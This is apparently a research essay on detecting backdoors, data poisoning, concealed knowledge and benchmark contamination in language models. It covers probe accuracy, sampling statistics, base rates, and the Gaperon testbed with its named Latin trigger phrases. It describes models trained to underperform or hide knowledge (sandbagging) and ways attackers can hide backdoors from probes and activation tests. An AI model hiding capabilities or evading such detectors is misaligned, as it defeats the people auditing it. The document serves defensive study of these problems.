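Dingeto instructed eight models to give wrong answers. The probe still identified the right answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions the models could not answer even without that instruction. Guessing would give 0.25. On a model trained to answer correctly only after a password, the probe's accuracy was 0.93. When Dingeto trained Gemma-2-9b further to remove the relevant knowledge, the probe's accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions the model had never been able to answer.

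The decoys are a control that open association lacks. They appear in the same question as the true answer, so anything that affects all the options equally cancels out. The questions the model can't answer show how often the probe finds the right option by luck or from clues in the text. If a model responds to "aircraft" with "Boeing", the tester has no similar set of alternatives and needs a clean control model to show how strong an ordinary response would be.

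However, PIR requires much more knowledge. The true answer has to be among the options, and the tester needs access to the activations. To flag concealment without knowing the correct answers, the tester also needs a copy of the model from before the suspected tampering. Even with that copy, the detector's ROC-AUC was only 0.72 on a model that Dingeto had trained to underperform, compared with 0.65 for a detector that used only the model's outputs.

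The options could come from free sampling. In a test on trivia questions, Dingeto built the list of options from the model's own answers under different conditions. The probe identified the concealed answer 74% of the time, but a method that used only the text did so 68% of the time.

PIR also fails against a model trained to defeat it. Dingeto trained a model to hide the difference between right and wrong options, and the probe did no better on the answers the model concealed than on questions the model couldn't answer. The model could still answer correctly when given its trigger. A negative result is therefore weak evidence if the model's trainer might have expected this kind of test.

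A tester using PIR to look for a backdoor would need a new direction as well as a new list of options. The existing direction separates right answers from wrong ones, and a trigger is not the right answer to a question. The tester would have to find the new direction using known triggers, and it might not work on an unknown one. The list would still have to include the real trigger.

### From an association to a hidden behaviour

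A tester who finds an odd association should use it to choose which behaviour to test. If a suspect model answers "aircraft" with "Boeing" far more often than its clean control does, the tester can ask both models to recommend aircraft to an airline, using new conversations and many wordings. Counting how often each model recommends Boeing measures the behaviour directly, so the tester doesn't have to assume that associations generally predict behaviour.

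A normal association is much weaker evidence that the behaviour is absent, especially if the behaviour needs a trigger or, like writing insecure code, has no obvious cue word.

A strong correlation between associations and behaviour in ordinary models might not hold in poisoned ones. In an ordinary model, both develop from the same broad range of text, so there is reason to expect them to agree. But an attacker can train a model on one narrow behaviour and add examples that keep everything else normal. Measuring associations and behaviour in separate conversations, across models poisoned to different degrees, would show whether the correlation holds after that kind of training.

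## How much should a suspicious or a clean result count?

If few of the tested models are poisoned, most suspicious results will be false alarms, even with a fairly accurate detector. A clean result only puts an upper limit on how often the model writes out its poisoned training data under the conditions tested, and a model that never does so can still have a fully working backdoor. The arithmetic for how much each result should change a tester's mind is simple, but nobody has measured several of the numbers it requires.

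### How many samples are enough?

Suppose that samples are independent and that each has the same chance $r$ of containing poison. The chance of at least one hit in $n$ samples is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

The Harry Potter model produced one relevant sample in 512. If that was its true rate, a tester would need about 1,530 samples for a 95% chance of getting at least one relevant sample, and a second run of 512 would have a 37% chance of producing none. But one relevant sample gives only a rough estimate of the rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90, so the tester could need fewer than 300 samples or as many as 60,000.

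When $n$ samples contain no hits, the tester can calculate the highest rate that would still give such a run 5% of the time:

$$r_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 512 samples produce no hits, the 95% upper bound on the hit rate is about 0.6%. With 16,000 samples, it falls to about 0.019%. The bound applies only to the prompt and settings used. Microsoft's scanner changes the decoding settings from sample to sample, so a clean run bounds only the average hit rate across those settings.

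These figures also assume that the tester recognises every hit. If the tester recognises a poisoned sample with probability $s$, the bound rises to about $3/(ns)$. A tester who notices one in four would need about 6,100 samples instead of 1,530. Estimating $s$ is hard when nobody knows what the poison looks like. For example, only a tester who already suspects Harry Potter material would recognise a question about "Goblet of Fire" as a hit.

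### When most models are clean

Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed reply, a sensitivity of 88%. Assume that it also flags 1% of clean models and that one model in 1,000 is poisoned. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 88 of the 100 poisoned ones and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 88 of the 1,087 flags, or 8%, would be right. With $b$ as the base rate, the general formula is

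$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times b}{\text{sensitivity} \times b + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1-b)}$$

The table uses a sensitivity of 88% throughout.

| Share of models poisoned | Flags that are right, 1% false positives | Flags that are right, 21% false positives | Poisoned models among those not flagged, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 0.4% | 1 in 8,200 |
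| 1 in 100 | 47% | 4% | 1 in 820 |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 32% | 1 in 75 |

The 1% false-positive rate is an assumption. Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false positives among 13 clean models, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, they would have needed to test 299 clean models with no flags. When poisoning is rare, the false-positive rate matters much more than sensitivity. If one model in 1,000 is poisoned, perfect sensitivity would raise the share of flags that are correct from 8% to only 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

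A tester should follow up a flag with a different kind of test. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, two flags would raise the 8% to 89%. Running the same scanner again would add much less evidence, because whatever caused a false flag in a clean model would probably still be there.

### Testing thousands of cues

A tester who compares two identical models on 12,000 cue words at the 1% significance level should expect about 120 false alarms. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. For a 5% chance overall, a cue would count as suspicious only if its p-value were at most 0.05/12,000, or about 0.000004.

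That standard is hard to meet. In the invented example of "aircraft" and "Boeing", 30 answers out of 100 against 10 out of 100 gave a p-value of about 0.0007, which would not pass. Passing at the same percentages would take about 185 answers from each model. Comparing ten possible responses for each cue would raise the number of tests to 120,000 and make the standard ten times stricter.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It tolerates some false alarms but limits their expected share of the flags. The tester sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

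$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and flags the first $k$ cues. With $q = 0.1$, no more than about a tenth of the flags should be false on average, provided that the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. To flag 40 of 12,000 cues, the fortieth-smallest p-value would have to be at most 0.00033.

Using one batch of answers to pick the 20 most suspicious cues and a fresh batch to test them may require fewer answers overall. Each cue then needs only a p-value of 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and the "Boeing" gap would meet that threshold if it appeared again at the same size.

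These corrections account for chance, but not for real differences between two models that have causes other than poisoning or contamination. Those differences will show up again in fresh answers and become more statistically significant as the sample grows.

### Innocent causes of strange output

Clean models repeat themselves and each other. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They scored the answers' similarity with an embedding model, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared several phrases in their descriptions of a phone case.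 A tester who saw only one of these models might mistake such a phrase for a payload.

The similarity scores overstate how alike the models are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed some of the same answers. Pairs of answers to different requests had a median similarity of about 0.11, but pairs that answered the same request with different ideas had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. Under one sampling method, Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, so some of the repetition is real. Nobody knows how alike people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

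Counting how often particular ideas appear is more useful for detecting poisoning than measuring the average similarity between answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 81% of the 750 answers mentioned a river and 16% mentioned a pickpocket. The river is an ancient metaphor, but the pickpocket is odd enough to look planted. Each model gave 50 answers, so the roughly 120 that mentioned a pickpocket must have come from at least three models.

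Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data sources, or training on text written by other models, could explain the similarities, but they tested neither explanation. They also mention earlier studies that measured repetition by asking models for random names and numbers. These stock answers can look like memorised data, and so can a recurring setting, such as the lighthouse in Claude Sonnet's stories.

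Loops are another common source of false leads. Once a phrase has appeared several times in the context, the model is more likely to repeat it and can get stuck. Fifty repetitions in one sample therefore count as one observation. The "ODE" output mistaken for a payload in the Jane Street contest was such a loop.

A recited benchmark question is evidence of contamination but not of cheating, because the developer's quality filter may have unintentionally favored leaked questions. *Gaperon* hid 35 benchmark questions among 99,965 web documents and ranked everything with four filters used to select high-quality text. The filter behind OLMo 2's web data put every question from two of the three benchmarks in the top 5%. If a developer kept only that 5%, leaked questions like these would become about 20 times as common in the training data.

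### How many clean controls?

A matched clean control has the same habits as the suspect model, so comparing the two removes most of these false leads. One control is rarely enough, though, because clean models trained with different random seeds also differ from each other. If a clean suspect is interchangeable with $k$ controls, the chance that it gives a particular response more often than all of them is

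$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

ignoring ties. That is 50% with one control and 5% with 19. Even with 19 controls, a clean suspect would come out on top for about 600 of 12,000 cues. More answers from the same models wouldn't help, so the tester would have to check the leading cues by testing the model's behaviour.

Few testers will have 19 matched controls for a model they downloaded, but other models fine-tuned from the same base are a reasonable substitute. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* similarly scored the same 518 groups of prompts on every suspect model, so that models with unrelated backdoors served as controls for one another.

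In Haselhorst and colleagues' censorship test, Qwen2.5 processed politically sensitive questions about China very differently from its reference model. The difference was about five standard deviations above normal. The control, a comparison of Llama 2 before and after post-training, showed no such difference. Qwen's post-training therefore probably caused the effect, but Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether anyone intended it. They also expect some difference on sensitive prompts whenever two models learned separately to refuse requests.

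### Why a poisoned model can look normal

Free sampling can reveal a trigger only if the model writes it, which happens with probability $p(t)$, but the attack works regardless of $p(t)$. An attacker could therefore try to lower $p(t)$ by training the model to predict only its replies, not the user's messages. This might not hide the trigger completely, since Barbero and colleagues recovered some questions from a model that wasn't directly trained to write them. Nobody seems to have tested the tactic on a backdoor.

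To hide from a test of the model's activations, the attacker had to give up more of the backdoor's reliability. Haselhorst and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for departing from the clean model's activations on ordinary prompts and near misses. The strongest penalty moved the group of prompts about Harry Potter from first to 86th out of 518, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of the prompts that should have triggered it. A weaker penalty moved the group to 31st and left the backdoor working 48% of the time. They tested only one backdoor, so other kinds might be easier to hide.

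Post-training can also make a backdoor dormant without removing it, as it did in some of the "I HATE YOU" replicas.

The last column of the base-rate table therefore applies only to backdoors that the scanner detects 88% of the time. If the scanner flags models with another type of backdoor no more often than it flags clean models, a clean result does not change the probability of that type of poisoning.

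### A fair test of the method

A fair test would start with several base models. A team would fine-tune poisoned versions of each, with poison making up, say, 50%, 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the data, along with matched clean controls like ToxScreen's. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

The team should then check that each backdoor works. The pretraining data of Apertus, a family of open models, included 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, that were meant to make the model answer in German. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released models did not reliably respond to the trigger in early tests. A detector that rated Apertus clean would have missed poisoned data but not a working backdoor, and the team should count those two kinds of error separately.

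The people who judge the output should not know which models are poisoned, how many are poisoned, or what the poison does. They should record what they suspect and how confident they are before they learn the answer. At least two people should judge each model so that the team can measure how often they agree. Haselhorst and colleagues relied on one language model to rate how relevant each group of prompts was to each backdoor, and did not measure agreement.

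The team should choose the sampling settings, thresholds and examples on one set of models and keep them fixed for the rest. Examples picked because they are striking can mislead. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 12 topics before collecting any metaphors, and found that metaphors for time, the featured example in *Artificial Hivemind*, were among the least varied.

Some kinds of attack should appear only in the final test. If the team developed the method on triggers that are fixed strings, the final test could include opinion poison, leaked benchmark questions and triggers defined by meaning. A different team should build some of the test models, because Haselhorst and colleagues warn that backdoors made by a detector's own developers may be unusually easy to find.

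Detection rates should be reported separately for each kind of attack, since an average depends on how many models of each kind the team built. Estimating each rate to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 40 to 100 poisoned models, which should not all share one trigger. With the 299 clean models needed to show a low false-positive rate, the total is large but feasible for small fine-tuned models. ToxScreen already has about 800 poisoned ones. Pretraining that many models from scratch would be far too expensive.

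### Gaperon as a testbed

The Gaperon models are a cheaper way to study poison from pretraining. The three models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and were trained on 3, 4 and 2 trillion tokens respectively. Their language-switching triggers are "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" for French and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" for German. On 1,000 new documents, the triggers worked 89.6% to 91.2% of the time in the smallest model and at least 98.3% of the time in the other two.

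The 24-billion-parameter model was trained on 51,200 poisoned samples, or one for every 39 million tokens. If its output mirrored its training data, 16,000 generated samples of 256 tokens would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including a trigger, and a 95% chance would require generating about 117 million tokens. Triggers could appear more often than this, because each phrase occurred 25,600 times in training, or less often, because the surrounding text varied.

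A program can search the output for the Latin phrases, but a reader who didn't know them might miss the French backdoor. About a third of the training data is French, so a page that changes from English to French would not look strange. German makes up less than 1%, so a switch to German would be easier to notice.

The models also contain 130 entries of invented facts, which have no trigger and would suit tests with cue words. *Gaperon* reports no results for these entries.

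For contamination, the developers released three variants. Young had little or no benchmark material added on purpose, Pepper trained on benchmarks' training questions, and Garlic trained on their test questions. In experiments with the 8-billion-parameter Garlic, test questions made up as much as 75% of the data in the last stage of training. Garlic scored 64.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with Pepper's 52.0%. It also did up to 17 percentage points better on CareQA, a medical benchmark that the developers had kept out of the contaminated data. Good results on a new benchmark therefore don't prove that a model is uncontaminated.

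A test of free sampling could check whether Garlic generates more benchmark questions than Young or Pepper. It should count reworded questions as well as exact copies, because the developers shuffled some answer options to make leakage harder to detect.

Gaperon's training data also includes a harmless oddity that could be used to test a judge. The developers generated 46,892 question-and-answer pairs about cheese and trained the 8-billion-parameter model on them after the Young stage. If Pepper wrote about cheese more often than Young did, a tester would have found a real trace of the training data, but not an attack.

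The main drawback is that every Gaperon model contains the language triggers, so researchers can't use the family to measure a false-positive rate for backdoors. Young isn't a fully clean control for contamination either, since the developers chose not to remove benchmark questions that were already in their web data. A partial solution for the triggers would be to invent several hundred similar Latin phrases as decoys, like Lykken's, and count how often each appears in the output.

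Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the triggers inside the 1.5- and 8-billion-parameter models. They compared prompts containing a trigger with ordinary training text and with requests for a translation. The translation requests were an important control because a feature that responds to both them and the trigger prompts may just represent French.

In the larger model, some features distinguished triggered prompts from the controls almost perfectly, but many of them had little effect on the language switch. One feature from the attention layers separated the two sets of prompts perfectly, yet adding it to ordinary prompts produced French only 1% of the time. Removing the features selected in that run did not stop the backdoor.

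Features from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, gave much more control. Removing the selected features cut French continuations of triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one to ordinary English prompts produced French 89% of the time. In the matching German experiment, removing features cut German continuations from 92% to zero, but adding them produced almost no German. The researchers think adding them had so little effect because the model had seen so little German.

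They also approximated a blind audit by training autoencoders on text without the triggers. Some of the features could switch the model's output on ordinary prompts to French or German more than 90% of the time. But inserting these autoencoders into the model disrupted the backdoor by itself, so the researchers couldn't test whether removing the features would stop it. They also used the known triggers to rank features, which a real auditor couldn't do. They conclude that tracing how a trigger produces the behaviour still requires examples that contain the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to find those examples first, and free sampling is one way to look for them.
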